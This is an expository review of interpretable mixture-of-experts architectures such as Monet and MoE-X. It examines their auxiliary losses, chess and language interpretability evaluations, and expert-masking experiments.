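In an older sense of the phrase, an interpretable mixture of experts is one whose experts a person can read in full. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) is a current example. It extends the Mixture of Decision Trees, in which each expert is a short series of yes-or-no questions about single features, such as whether a flower's petals are longer than 2 centimetres. The paper adds two other kinds of expert. A linear support vector machine separates classes with a flat boundary, and quadratic discriminant analysis describes each class as a cloud of points with its own centre and shape.

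The router is the same linear function and softmax as in many language models, without the selection step, and the experts share no parameters. Each expert *j* gives a probability for each class *y*, and the mixture averages them:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_j g_j(x)\,P_j(y\mid x)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first divides responsibility for each example among the experts. If the router weights a tree and a support vector machine equally, and they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class, the tree gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of the responsibility. The second step refits each expert, giving more weight to examples for which it has more responsibility, and moves the router's weights towards the new division.

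Chatterjee and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets, eight of them artificial. In one artificial dataset, the true boundary between two classes is two straight lines that meet at a kink. The mixture assigned one line mainly to the support vector machine, the other to discriminant analysis, and a region near the bottom to a tree. A reader can see how the experts specialise by drawing each one's region and rule on the same plot.

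Dividing the work among experts this way did little for accuracy. The three clearest gains over trees alone, of 0.03 to 0.05, came on artificial datasets where discriminant analysis handled every example. When one expert handles over 90% of the data, Chatterjee and colleagues also train that expert alone and report the better of the two results, which favours their method. Where several experts shared the work, the mixture and the trees differed by about 0.01 at most, using the better tree depth for each.

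A decision tree is interpretable in a different sense from a Monet expert. Readers can inspect its rule even when the tree handles several unrelated kinds of case. A Monet expert may respond only to chemical compounds, but the calculation it performs on them may still be obscure.

The method is hard to transfer to a language model. Its rules are readable because its inputs have names, but the input in the middle of a transformer is a vector of perhaps 2,048 unnamed numbers, and the model's features generally don't line up with single entries. A reader would learn nothing from a test such as "is entry 417 above 0.3?", and a tree of depth 3 can apply only three such tests to each input.

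The outputs are also a problem, because these datasets have at most six classes, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Discriminant analysis needs about 2.1 million numbers to describe the shape of one class in 2,048 dimensions, so 50,000 tokens would take 105 billion. Inner layers have no classes to predict. They learn to produce whatever helps the later layers, using gradients passed back through the model. A decision tree gives no useful gradients, because a small change in its input usually leaves its output the same. It would also need refitting whenever the earlier layers changed.

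The multilinear and decoder designs show that simple experts can work inside a language model if they are linear. A linear map is about as simple as a model can be, but people can't read one that turns 3,072 unnamed activations into 768 unnamed outputs. To interpret such an expert, researchers still have to collect the text that activates it and guess what the examples have in common.

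## Which training objectives push an expert towards one concept?

None of these designs has a loss that directly measures whether an expert stands for one concept. A training loss must be computable at every step, and nobody knows how to compute that. Researchers therefore reward something they can measure, such as even use of the experts, confident routing, few active neurons, or experts that differ from one another. A model can do well on any of these while its experts still mix several concepts.

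### Spreading tokens evenly

The most common extra term is the load-balancing loss. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give its standard form for a layer with *N* experts:

$$L_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,p_i$$

Here *f_i* is the share of tokens for which the router selects expert *i*, and *p_i* is the average probability it gives that expert before the selection. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token. If each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and an average probability of 0.25, the loss is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If one expert gets 70% and the others 10% each, with matching probabilities, the loss is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. Because *f_i* comes from counting tokens, it has no gradient. Training lowers the loss by changing *p_i*, and it pushes *p_i* down hardest for the experts that get the most tokens.

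Without this term, an expert that the router selects often early on gets more training, improves, and receives still more tokens, until a few experts process most of the tokens. Uneven routing also slows large models that place their experts on different chips, because the layer can't finish until the busiest chip does.

Balancing the load across experts makes them harder to interpret because concepts differ enormously in frequency. If two of eight experts are active for each token, a perfectly balanced expert receives a quarter of all tokens. A concept that occurs in one token in a thousand would make up only 0.4% of that expert's tokens, even if the router sent every instance there, so almost all of the expert's work would have to be something else.

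Adding experts changes how common a concept must be to fill one expert, but equally used experts still can't fit concepts that are not equally common. With 2,000 experts and two active per token, a balanced expert receives one token in a thousand. A concept found in one token of ten would have to be split over 100 experts, and one found in one token of 100,000 would make up only 1% of its expert's input.

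In practice, the load-balancing loss has only a weak effect. Yang and colleagues multiply it by 0.001, so a model can keep a rarely used expert if doing so makes its text predictions much better. The loss also constrains whole experts more than individual neurons, so a frequently used expert in MoE-X can still contain a neuron that fires once in a thousand tokens.

### How many texts to balance over

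The effect of a load-balancing loss depends largely on which tokens it covers. Most training software calculates the loss separately on each chip, which may hold only a few texts at a time. When those texts all come from one domain, as they often do, the loss spreads that domain across every expert.

Qiu and colleagues changed this by adding up the counts *f_i* across all chips before calculating the loss. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, 0.6 billion of them active, balancing over 512 sequences instead of 4 lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.038. With 4 sequences, no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens from any of the three domains they plotted, but with 512, many experts handled over 20% of the mathematical tokens. An even spread would give each expert about 6% at most.

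The wider batch might have helped only because more tokens give a steadier count. To check, they balanced over a random sample of the full batch that was no larger than the narrow batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full batch, so the variety of the texts mattered, not the number of tokens.

*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) describes another way to loosen the constraint, used in DeepSeek-V3, and argues that it gives experts the most freedom to specialise. The method replaces the loss with a correction to each expert's score, which is adjusted during training to even out the load. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, however, the method had a perplexity of 8.521 when it balanced the load over 4 sequences, which was worse than the ordinary loss. Balancing over 512 sequences lowered it to 8.080. Dropping the loss does not help if the correction still enforces balance within a few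 similar texts.

A preference for mathematics is much broader than a single concept. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that neurons that matter to only one domain are concentrated in certain experts, but it describes even those experts as mixed.

### Monet's pair of losses

Monet replaces the usual balancing term with a uniformity loss and adds an ambiguity loss. Both apply to the routing weights *g*¹ and *g*² of its half-experts, the 512 stored pieces of each kind that it combines into experts. With *H* heads, the formulas are

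$$L_{\text{unif}}=-\frac{1}{2H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(\ln g^1_{hi}+\ln g^2_{hi}\right)$$

$$L_{\text{amb}}=\frac{1}{2H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[(1-\max_i g^1_{hi})+(1-\max_j g^2_{hj})\Big]$$

The uniformity loss is lowest, at ln 512 (about 6.24), when all 512 weights are equal. The ambiguity loss is lowest when one half-expert has all the weight. A head that splits its weight 0.9 to 0.1 between two half-experts has an ambiguity of 0.1, and an even split gives 0.5.

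Park and colleagues write that routing should be uniform across tokens "but specialized within each token". A single token's routing can't be both uniform and specialized, but the two aims are compatible if the model measures uniformity on weights averaged over many tokens. The printed formula for uniformity leaves out this averaging, but the published figures require it. If a head gives half of its weight to one half-expert on every token, the uniformity loss for single tokens can't fall below 6.92, and the reported loss is lower, at 6.280. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) pairs the same two aims in an autoencoder, and its formula for balance includes the average over the batch.

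Balancing the use of half-experts constrains a model less than balancing the use of whole experts. With two bottom halves and two top halves, each used for half the tokens, the four pairs could each process a quarter of the tokens, or two pairs could process half each while the other two go unused. The uniformity loss is the same in both cases. Monet's experts can therefore differ in how often they are used, as concepts differ in how often they occur, even though their halves are used about equally.

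Park and colleagues tested the two losses on the 1.4-billion-parameter model by varying λ, the weight on both in the total loss. They measured accuracy as the average over eight benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| λ | Uniformity | Ambiguity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no extra losses | 6.433 | 0.611 | 0.505 |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 (chosen) | 6.280 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
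| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.260 | 0.502 |

Even without the losses, routing was not badly uneven. A score of 6.433 would result if half of the half-experts received 57% more than an equal share and the rest 57% less. At the chosen weight, that figure falls to 28%. The losses changed ambiguity more. The strongest half-expert in a head held 39% of the weight on average without the losses, 50% at the chosen setting and 74% at the highest.

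Accuracy hardly changed, and with one model per setting, a difference of half a percentage point may be chance. The ablation doesn't measure interpretability. Park and colleagues chose λ for its accuracy, so they may have passed over a setting with more readable experts. If confident routing makes experts easier to read, the highest λ should have produced the most readable ones, though with accuracy 0.8 points lower. Because a single λ controls both losses, the table also doesn't separate their effects.

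Neither loss is probably enough to make an expert carry one concept. A router that picked half-experts at random for each token and put all its weight on them would minimize both losses, because it would be fully confident on each token and use the experts evenly overall. Yet its experts would not represent any concept. Only the ordinary text-prediction loss pushes the router to group similar tokens. The extra losses make the router's choices sharper but don't affect which concepts those choices reflect.

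### Sparsity through the router's gradient

MoE-X has no separate loss for sparsity and relies on the gradients that pass through its router's scores to the experts' input weights. Suppose two experts are active, with raw scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ and routing scores *g*₁ and *g*₂. If δ is the gradient of the total loss with respect to the layer's output, then through the routing scores

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_1}=g_1g_2\;\delta\cdot(E_1-E_2),\qquad \frac{\partial s_1}{\partial r_1}=-\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-r_1^2/2}$$

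where *r*₁ is the ratio from which the router predicts the share of active neurons. The first expression is negative when relying more on expert 1 would improve the prediction, and training then makes that expert sparser by lowering *r*₁.

The second expression shows that this pressure fades as the router predicts that fewer neurons will fire. Its size is 0.80 when the prediction is 50%, 0.19 at 4.5%, and less than 0.01 at 0.1%. The mechanism can make a dense expert sparse but has little effect on one that is already very sparse, which may keep experts from becoming completely inactive.

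Yang and colleagues also tried and dropped an L1 penalty, which directly penalizes total activation strength. It pushes down every active neuron on every token, however useful the neuron is. They don't explain why it failed, but a feed-forward layer can reduce this penalty without switching any neurons off. If three neurons have activations of 4, 2 and 1, the model can shrink these to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and make the neurons' output vectors ten times as long. The penalty falls to a tenth of what it was, but the layer's output is the same and all three neurons are still active. Sparse autoencoders usually prevent this by fixing the length of their dictionary vectors.

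Sparsity is also a proxy for carrying one concept. A neuron that fires on 4% of tokens may respond to one concept that occurs in 4% of tokens, or to forty unrelated concepts that each occur in 0.1%.

### Losses that push experts apart

Some recent losses directly encourage specialisation. In *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that load balancing starts a vicious circle. It sends tokens to poorly suited experts, so the experts learn similar things, and the router's scores for them then become more uniform.

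An orthogonality loss penalises the experts selected for a token when they return similar outputs. For each pair of experts, it projects each output onto the other and adds the squared lengths of the two projections. If two experts return (3, 0) and (2, 2), the projections are (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 0), and the penalty is 4.5 + 4 = 8.5. If they return (3, 0) and (0, 2), the penalty is zero. Halving both outputs also cuts the penalty to a quarter, without making the experts more different.

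They also add a variance loss, which rewards routing scores that vary from token to token. Write *s_ij* for the score of expert *j* on token *i*, and *s̄_j* for that expert's average over *T* tokens. The experts' variances add up to

$$\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(s_j)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}^2-\sum_j \bar s_j^{\,2}$$

The first term on the right is largest when all of each token's weight goes to one expert, and the subtracted term is smallest when average use is equal across experts. The variance loss therefore combines two goals for which Monet uses separate losses.

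Guo and colleagues argue that these terms don't conflict with load balancing, because routing can be decisive and balanced at once. For example, two tokens with scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are each routed decisively, and together they use both experts equally. This doesn't resolve the separate conflict between load balancing and rare concepts.

The researchers fine-tuned three existing mixture-of-experts models, each on 6,000 examples per benchmark. Overlap between experts fell by up to 45%, the variance of the routing scores rose by more than 150%, and their method was the most accurate of those compared in over 85% of 33 tests. They did not examine what any expert responded to.

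In *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026), however, Hu, Cao and colleagues trained models from scratch with both of Guo and colleagues' losses. They tested three sizes of two designs, and perplexity rose in all six models, from 9.68 to 9.84 in the largest standard one. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the result suggests that a benefit in fine-tuning need not carry over to pre-training. It also shows that pre-training with such losses is possible, although *Function Over Form* (2026) maintains that their overhead restricts them to later stages.

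Hu and colleagues propose two other losses, which together lowered perplexity in that model to 9.48. Adding the z-loss, a common stabilising term for routers, gave the best result, 9.42. Some of the improvement from the new losses may not need specialisation, because the z-loss by itself reached 9.52 and did better than the new losses in two of the six models.

Their specialisation loss penalises the squared cosine between the lists of neuron activations of two experts that are active on the same token. It compares neuron 1 in one expert with neuron 1 in the other, but the order of neurons inside an expert is arbitrary. If two experts contain the same two neurons in opposite order, their activations might be (3, 0) and (0, 3). The cosine is then zero, so there is no penalty, even though the experts do exactly the same thing. A low cosine therefore doesn't rule out duplication, although a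 high one does reveal it, as Hu and colleagues say.

The other loss, for coupling, is meant to make tokens follow steady paths from an expert in one layer to an expert in the next. For each expert *e* in a layer, it rewards the product of that expert's probability *s_e* and the probabilities *s′_ν* of the *k* experts in the next layer that give the highest products. These are the same *k* experts for every *e*, since *s_e* multiplies all the candidates equally. Calling this set *K′*, the printed formula simplifies to

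$$-\sum_e\sum_{\nu\in K'} s_e\,s'_\nu=-\Big(\sum_e s_e\Big)\sum_{\nu\in K'} s'_\nu=-\sum_{\nu\in K'} s'_\nu$$

because the probabilities *s_e* add up to 1. What remains is a reward for confident routing in the next layer, much like Monet's ambiguity loss, with no term that links particular experts. Hu and colleagues do find clearer paths between layers in a model trained this way, perhaps because confident routers are more consistent. Monet gets steady paths more bluntly, by using one set of routing scores for four layers.

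Penalising similar weights, rather than similar behaviour, does not appear to make experts behave differently. In *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, Kim (2026) treated each expert's input weights as one vector and penalised overlap between these vectors, in a model with about 130 million parameters and eight experts per layer. The overlap was only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the penalty was added. The penalty more than doubled it, and Kim could not establish why. The overlap between the experts' outputs stayed near 0.57 at every penalty strength, which means that two experts acting on the same token returned vectors only about 40 degrees apart on average.

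Kim points out that two weight matrices can be orthogonal when flattened into vectors and still respond similarly to actual text. Shuffling an expert's neurons also gives it a very different weight vector without changing its function. The model was small and had no load balancing, so the result may not hold for larger models.

Even if these losses worked perfectly, they would solve only part of the problem, because they compare experts with one another on a single token, while monosemanticity depends on what one expert does across many tokens. An expert could differ from the experts it is compared with on every token and still handle unrelated concepts such as tax law, Korean and chess.

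### Experts assigned to domains

A more direct approach is to decide in advance what each expert is for. *EMO* (2026) cites two methods, FlexOlmo and BTX, that build experts around predefined domains such as mathematics, biology and code. The biology expert, for example, is labelled before training, so researchers don't have to infer its subject afterwards.

The name describes where the expert's text came from, though, not what the expert responds to. A biology article discusses enzymes but also contains commas, dates, percentages and citations, and the biology expert has to process all of them, so this kind of expert is polysemantic by design.

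*EMO* criticises domain labels because they can be ambiguous, are hard to obtain for a whole training set, and build in human biases. It uses document boundaries instead, because tokens in one document usually come from one domain. The router chooses a pool of experts for each document, then selects each token's active experts from that pool. Different documents can use different pools, so domains can emerge without labels. This conflicts with a balancing loss calculated over a few texts, which would spread each document over all the experts. The specialised unit is a group of experts, which is even broader than a single expert.

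Finer labels would bring named experts closer to monosemantic ones. Chaudhari and colleagues propose defining an expert's specialisation by the features it represents rather than by its share of the load, but they work with toy models whose features they chose. In chess, where labels are easy to produce, one could train one neuron for each of the 768 properties of the board. Those neurons would be monosemantic only because they were trained to be, and only for the listed properties. Coverage and reconstruction use the same list, so they could no longer test whether the model had separated any other concepts.

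## Which designs test as more interpretable, and how fair are the tests?

Monet and MoE-X train without concept labels, so researchers can only check after training whether their parts stand for single concepts. Park and colleagues mainly offer examples of Monet's experts as evidence. Yang and colleagues scored the interpretability of MoE-X and several other models, including Monet, on chess, and ran a second test on ordinary text. MoE-X had the best chess scores, while Monet scored below an ordinary dense model. But the chess test doesn't measure what Monet's designers claim for Monet, and the models weren't compared on equal terms.

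### Monet's example experts

The main figure in Park and colleagues' paper shows eight experts, each with the tokens that received its highest routing scores. The clearest example is an expert for US states. Its top ten tokens come from the names of seven states, in forms as different as "Va", the "ota" in "South Dakota" and the "O" in "COLORADO". An expert that only matched spelling could hardly group these. The figure also includes the "Chemical Compounds" expert, one that favours the endings of "Maxwell" and "Einstein", and one that responds to text strings, from a model trained on code.

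Two of the experts respond to the token "Bay", one in words such as "Bayesian" and "Bayes" and the other in "Bay Area". The model processes text from left to right and splits "Bayesian" into pieces, so at "Bay" it has no access to the rest of the word. The router can distinguish the two uses only by the text before them, which is good evidence that these experts respond to context as well as spelling.

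The label "Bay Areas" fits the second expert poorly, though. Seven of its ten highest scores are for the word "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority" and "Portland Water Bureau". Perhaps the expert stands for regional institutions in the United States, but the Bay Area is not an institution. By contrast, all ten examples for the "Bayesian" expert are about statistics.

The percentages in the figure are also easy to misread. One expert reaches 104%, so the scores must be sums over several heads. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the weights from eight heads add up to 800% for each token, so the "Bay Areas" expert's highest score, 48%, is only 6% of the total. The US states expert gets about 10% of the total at most. Even in the best examples, most of the layer's output comes from other experts.

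Park and colleagues also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. They averaged the embeddings (vectors representing tokens) of the tokens that activate an expert, put the average in place of a word, and asked the model what the word means. For an expert that fires on the last piece of "cartilage", two of the four published answers describe a thin protective membrane and a third describes a flexible, often gelatinous substance that supports cells and tissues, but none of them mentions cartilage. For an expert that fires on "Expertise", the first answer is closer: a person with a particular skill or talent.

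This method needs no outside language model, but it describes only the tokens that the expert receives, not the expert's weights or what the expert adds to the output. An average of "cartilage" tokens might produce similar answers in a model with no experts.

The larger problem is that the examples are selected. With six routers, the 1.4-billion-parameter model has about 1.6 million numbered experts, and Park and colleagues don't report what share of them has a clear theme. The lists also leave out text that gives an expert a lower score. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the self-descriptions is only qualitative and leave quantitative evaluation as an open question. Their numerical evidence comes from removing large groups of experts together and measuring what knowledge the model loses.

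### The chess comparison

Yang and colleagues reported scores for both designs. They trained 8-layer models on chess records and scored the neurons in the sixth layer on coverage and reconstruction. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well many precise neurons together recover the whole position.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
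|---|---|---|
| Dense GPT-2 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X is first on both scores, but on coverage it leads the Switch Transformer by only 0.004. The dense model beats PEER and both versions of Monet. It also beats two dense models with activation functions that earlier researchers had proposed as easier to interpret. The one with softmax linear units scored 0.306 and 0.343, and the one with a gated unit called GEGLU scored 0.255 and 0.394. All these models predicted the records about equally well, so the differences don't arise because some models failed to learn chess.

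Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support and that the field needs a thorough re-evaluation. The comparison is useful because it tests designs from different research groups in the same way, but it has enough gaps that the same caution should apply to the design that scored best.

### Why did Monet score low?

Yang and colleagues are suspicious of how Monet builds experts from rows and columns, because this ties the experts' routing scores together. They argue that experts must function independently to be interpretable, and that tied scores prevent this.

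They don't test this explanation, and their table supports it only weakly. PEER has a milder form of the same constraint, so it should score higher than Monet. It does on coverage, but on reconstruction it scores lowest of the six models. The vertical version of Monet should also score higher than the horizontal one, because half of its output weights don't depend on the pairing, but it scores lower on both measures.

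A simpler possibility is that Monet has fewer neurons. The Monet language models have as many as an ordinary dense layer. If the chess version did too, it had about 4,096, compared with 16,384 for MoE-X. A layer with more neurons to choose from tends to score higher on coverage.

### How evenly matched were the models?

Yang and colleagues matched the models by active but not total parameters. With eight experts, each feed-forward layer in MoE-X and the Switch Transformer had about 17 million weights, compared with 4 million in the dense model.

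Matching active parameters makes sense for finding the most readable model for a given amount of computation, but it doesn't show whether the mixture of experts or the larger number of neurons produced the higher scores. Scoring a random quarter of MoE-X's neurons would control for the number of neurons, giving it as many candidates for each property as the dense model has. For Monet, the meaning of "active" is also unclear, because the layer computes even its idle neurons. The paper doesn't report how it counted those neurons, or how many experts and heads Monet and PEER had.

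The models may also have started from different kinds of weights. Yang and colleagues upcycled MoE-X but don't say whether they upcycled any of its rivals. They could have upcycled the Switch Transformer by copying the dense layer into each expert. PEER's one-neuron experts and Monet's small experts can't hold a copy of that layer, so both models probably started from random weights.

MoE-X scored above PEER and both versions of Monet even when trained from scratch, so upcycling doesn't explain Monet's low position. Training from scratch did shrink MoE-X's lead over horizontal Monet on reconstruction from 0.31 to 0.13, and its lead over the Switch Transformer may come entirely from upcycling.

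Even the length of training is uncertain. The main text gives 60,000 steps for every model, but the settings table in the appendix gives 600,000. With 100 games in a batch, each model was trained on less than half of the 16 million games if the first figure is right, and on each game almost four times if the second is. A design whose neurons become readable slowly could look worse after a short run and catch up in a long one.

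The choice of layer may also have favoured some models. Yang and colleagues picked the sixth layer because reconstruction peaked there in a dense model, but Monet or PEER might peak in a different layer. Scoring every layer of each model would show whether the choice affected the comparison.

The team that designed MoE-X also built the versions of Monet and PEER that MoE-X beat. This is common in machine learning and doesn't imply bad faith, but researchers usually know how to tune their own design and may not know the settings that a rival's designers have worked out. Monet has several such settings, including the number of heads and the strength of its two extra losses. Park and colleagues developed Monet on language models of 850 million parameters or more, and the same settings may not suit a small chess model that reads one character at a time.

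### Scoring Monet's neurons and not its experts

The chess scores apply to single neurons, but Park and colleagues claim that Monet's experts are monosemantic. They interpret an expert by its routing score and say little about the 12 to 24 neurons inside it.

Yang and colleagues partly allow for this by multiplying each neuron's activation by its expert's routing score. Suppose an expert is monosemantic, and the router selects it only when there is a white knight on f3. Its neurons then produce nonzero values only in those positions, so each one is a precise detector of the knight and looks monosemantic, whatever else its input pattern matches.

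In Monet this works only if each pair of half-experts has its own scores. Each bottom half belongs to 512 experts, so its neurons would appear in the list 512 times, each time with a different routing score. With 262,144 experts, there would be millions of values per token. Adding up the 512 copies takes much less computation, but the result reflects only the routing weight of the bottom half, so the test would not measure the pairs, which are the units that Park and colleagues interpret. The paper doesn't specify which method its authors used.

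This defence doesn't apply to PEER, because each of its experts is a single neuron. A score for its neurons is therefore also a score for its experts, and PEER still did worse than the dense model. This suggests that making experts very small isn't enough to make each unit represent one board property.

Chess may also be a poor test of designs whose router picks only a few concepts per token. If each of Monet's eight heads puts its weight on one pair, at most eight experts are active, which is too few to represent all 32 pieces on a full board. Its experts might instead represent readable concepts that aren't among the listed properties, such as "the file letter in a bishop's move" or "the move after a capture".

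A fairer test would treat the routing scores themselves as detectors and calculate their coverage. The formula works unchanged for any number that varies from token to token.

### What the chess scores mean in absolute terms

MoE-X comes close to Karvonen and colleagues' best sparse autoencoders on reconstruction but scores lower on coverage, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X does better than a 4,096-feature autoencoder with the same total number of parameters. But in their earlier study of width, such an autoencoder scored 0.45 on coverage, higher than MoE-X's 0.428 in the main table.

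Mid-range reconstruction scores may also mean less than they appear to. Shi and colleagues cite a score of 0.52 for the first layer of a model, where classifiers find little information about the board. The score was this high because it included pieces still on their starting squares. Nearly every piece is on its starting square in the first few moves of a game, so a neuron that detects only that a game has just begun can detect "white king on e1" and many similar properties with high precision.

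Yang and colleagues score the full board and don't mention excluding pieces still on their starting squares. If their scores include those pieces, Monet (0.528 and 0.482) and PEER (0.426) score no higher than a layer could if it encoded almost nothing about the position. MoE-X's score of 0.840 is well above that level. Counting only pieces that have moved would show how much of each score comes from tracking the game.

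### Detection accuracy

Unlike chess, English has no list of properties to check units against, so researchers use a language model as the judge. Detection accuracy measures how well the model can predict when a unit fires from a written description of that unit.

In Yang and colleagues' version, an explainer model reads 20 short passages that activate a neuron and writes a brief description, such as "times of day". A scorer model then reads the description and new passages, five at a time, and predicts whether each passage activates the neuron. They used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, for both roles. The scorer judges 100 passages that activate the neuron and 100 that don't. If it is right about 80 of the first group and 95 of the second, the detection accuracy is 175/200 = 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

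The activating passages include ten from each tenth of the activation range, from weakest to strongest. This improves on lists of top examples because a neuron that fires weakly on unrelated text gets a lower score.

However, the test can give a high score to a feature that stands for two unrelated things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. If the explainer identifies both, it can write "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles", and the scorer will be right almost every time, giving the feature a score near 1. If the explainer identifies only Socrates, and half of the activating passages are about Los Angeles, the scorer still gets 50 of the 100 activating passages and all 100 of the others right. The feature then scores 0.75, well above guessing.

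Choosing the non-activating passages at random makes the task even easier. Few mention anything similar to either subject, so the scorer rarely has to distinguish Socrates from Plato or Los Angeles from San Diego, and a vague description can score as well as an exact one. Detection accuracy therefore shows whether people could describe a unit, but not whether it carries one concept.

### The language test

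Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of MoE-X on web text and measured detection accuracy for 1,000 randomly selected features. MoE-X small did about as well as a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, and MoE-X medium did better. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than a set of chosen examples, and the test doesn't depend on a list of concepts drawn up in advance.

The models differ in size, though. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. MoE-X small uses 180 million for each token and MoE-X medium uses 555 million, and both store several times as many. The medium model also has 24 layers, twice as many as the small one. There is no result for an autoencoder on GPT-2 medium, so the gain from small to medium can't be credited to MoE-X alone, since a larger model might have clearer features whichever method is used to read them.

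Ordinary GELU neurons pose a different problem, because nearly all of them are always active if any nonzero output counts. A judge therefore needs a cut-off to decide whether a passage activates a neuron, and the paper doesn't give one. The comparison between MoE-X and the autoencoder avoids this problem if both produce exact zeros.

The language test did not include Monet or PEER, even though Monet was designed for language. Detection accuracy would work equally well on Monet's experts, with an expert counted as active whenever its routing score exceeds a threshold.

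Yang and colleagues' example neurons are also rather shallow. They list 15 from MoE-X small, and almost all respond to the form of the text, such as currency symbols, hashtags, dates in figures or words in capitals. Only the neuron for times of day clearly concerns meaning. The accompanying sentences, such as "The box weighs 5 kg", read more like illustrations than excerpts from web pages. A neuron for hashtags can be perfectly monosemantic, but an engineer can learn little from it about the model's knowledge. Monet's examples were also selected, but they include more subject matter.

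### Larger tests and replications

Both papers passed peer review at machine learning conferences in 2025, Monet's at ICLR and MoE-X's at ICML. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the chess comparison or the MoE-X language test, or a larger test that includes both designs. The closest study, *The Expert Strikes Back*, compares neurons in ordinary mixtures of experts with those in dense models, so it is more relevant to whether these designs are needed than to which of them works best.

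A survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, covers Monet and MoE-X alongside other models designed to be interpretable. It finds no widely accepted way to measure how interpretable such models are. Most evaluations use substitutes such as sparsity, which doesn't guarantee that a unit has a clear meaning. The survey also notes that researchers have tested most of these architectures, including Monet, only at small or moderate scale.

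*Interpretable by Construction*, an informal status report on the forum LessWrong, describes a project that extends PEER and Monet with pools of tiny experts. The pools have specialised in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations. But the report's author says that the project has not yet shown that single experts are monosemantic, and that knowing what an expert fires on is different from knowing what it computes. The models have under 1 billion parameters and trained for less than a day on one or two graphics processors.

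A reader's comment on that post suggests that two units may each have one meaning when active alone and a third when active together, which single-unit tests can miss. For example, unit 1 could mean "dog", unit 2 "cat", and both together "bird". Detection accuracy might show that unit 1 also fires on birds, but not that the model needs unit 2 to tell birds from dogs. The author proposes checking whether pairs of experts fire together more often than chance would predict. That wouldn't be enough, because separate units for "Korean text" and "Seoul" would also fire together while each keeps one meaning. The check would also have to cover whether the passages where both units fire share a subject that neither unit has alone.

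Park and colleagues have published Monet's code and trained models, so another group could take a random sample of its experts, run this check on them and measure their detection accuracy.

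## Does removing an expert remove only its knowledge?

The tokens that activate an expert show when the router selects it, but not whether the model needs its output. An expert could get high routing scores on every chemical formula and still add a vector that later layers ignore. Researchers can test this with expert masking, in which they set the routing scores of chosen experts to zero and measure how the model's performance changes. If its chemistry answers get worse but its history answers don't, the masked experts were helping with chemistry and contributing little to history.

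Park and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind on Monet models with 1.4 billion parameters, masking experts for academic subjects, programming languages and toxic language.

### Choosing which experts to mask

For the first experiment, Park and colleagues compared each expert's routing probability across 14 subjects. They labelled an expert a specialist in a subject if its probability there was at least twice its second highest. For example, an expert whose two highest probabilities are 0.0006 on biology and 0.0003 on health counts as a biology specialist. With 0.0005 on biology, it would count as a generalist.

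Under this rule, 32% of the model's numbered experts are specialists. History has the most, with 118,407, and the "Other" category has the fewest, with 11,045.

The rule measures an expert's preference but not its importance, so a rarely used expert can pass as easily as a frequently used one. The paper doesn't report how much routing weight the specialists receive or which text the researchers used to measure the probabilities.

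Monet's pairing makes the rule easier to meet. Suppose two paired half-experts each get 1.5 times as much weight on biology as on any other subject. If their weights vary independently within each subject, the pair's ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the pair counts as a biology expert although neither half would on its own.

### Fourteen academic subjects

The researchers masked one subject's experts at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They did the same with three other models. OLMoE is an ordinary mixture of experts with 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active. The second was a dense model about the size of Monet, in which they suppressed neurons. The third was Google's Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders, in which they suppressed features. Averaged over the 14 subjects, the published scores give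 these results:

| Model | Accuracy before | Change in the target subject | Change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 35.2% | −2.7 points | −0.2 points |
| OLMoE | 43.1% | −4.9 points | −2.2 points |
| Dense model | 35.5% | −2.2 points | −1.1 points |
| Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope | 43.4% | −4.2 points | −4.0 points |

Monet's score fell about 15 times as much in the target subject as in other subjects, while for OLMoE and the dense model the ratio was about two. The number of masked experts doesn't explain Monet's result. Masking its 39,551 biology experts lowered its biology score by 4.7 points, but masking three times as many history experts lowered that score by only 0.5.

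Masking is less selective for some subjects. Masking the computer science experts lowered the score by 1.1 points in computer science, but by 1.8 in business and 2.1 in engineering. The engineering category has only 145 questions, so a drop of 2.1 points is three questions.

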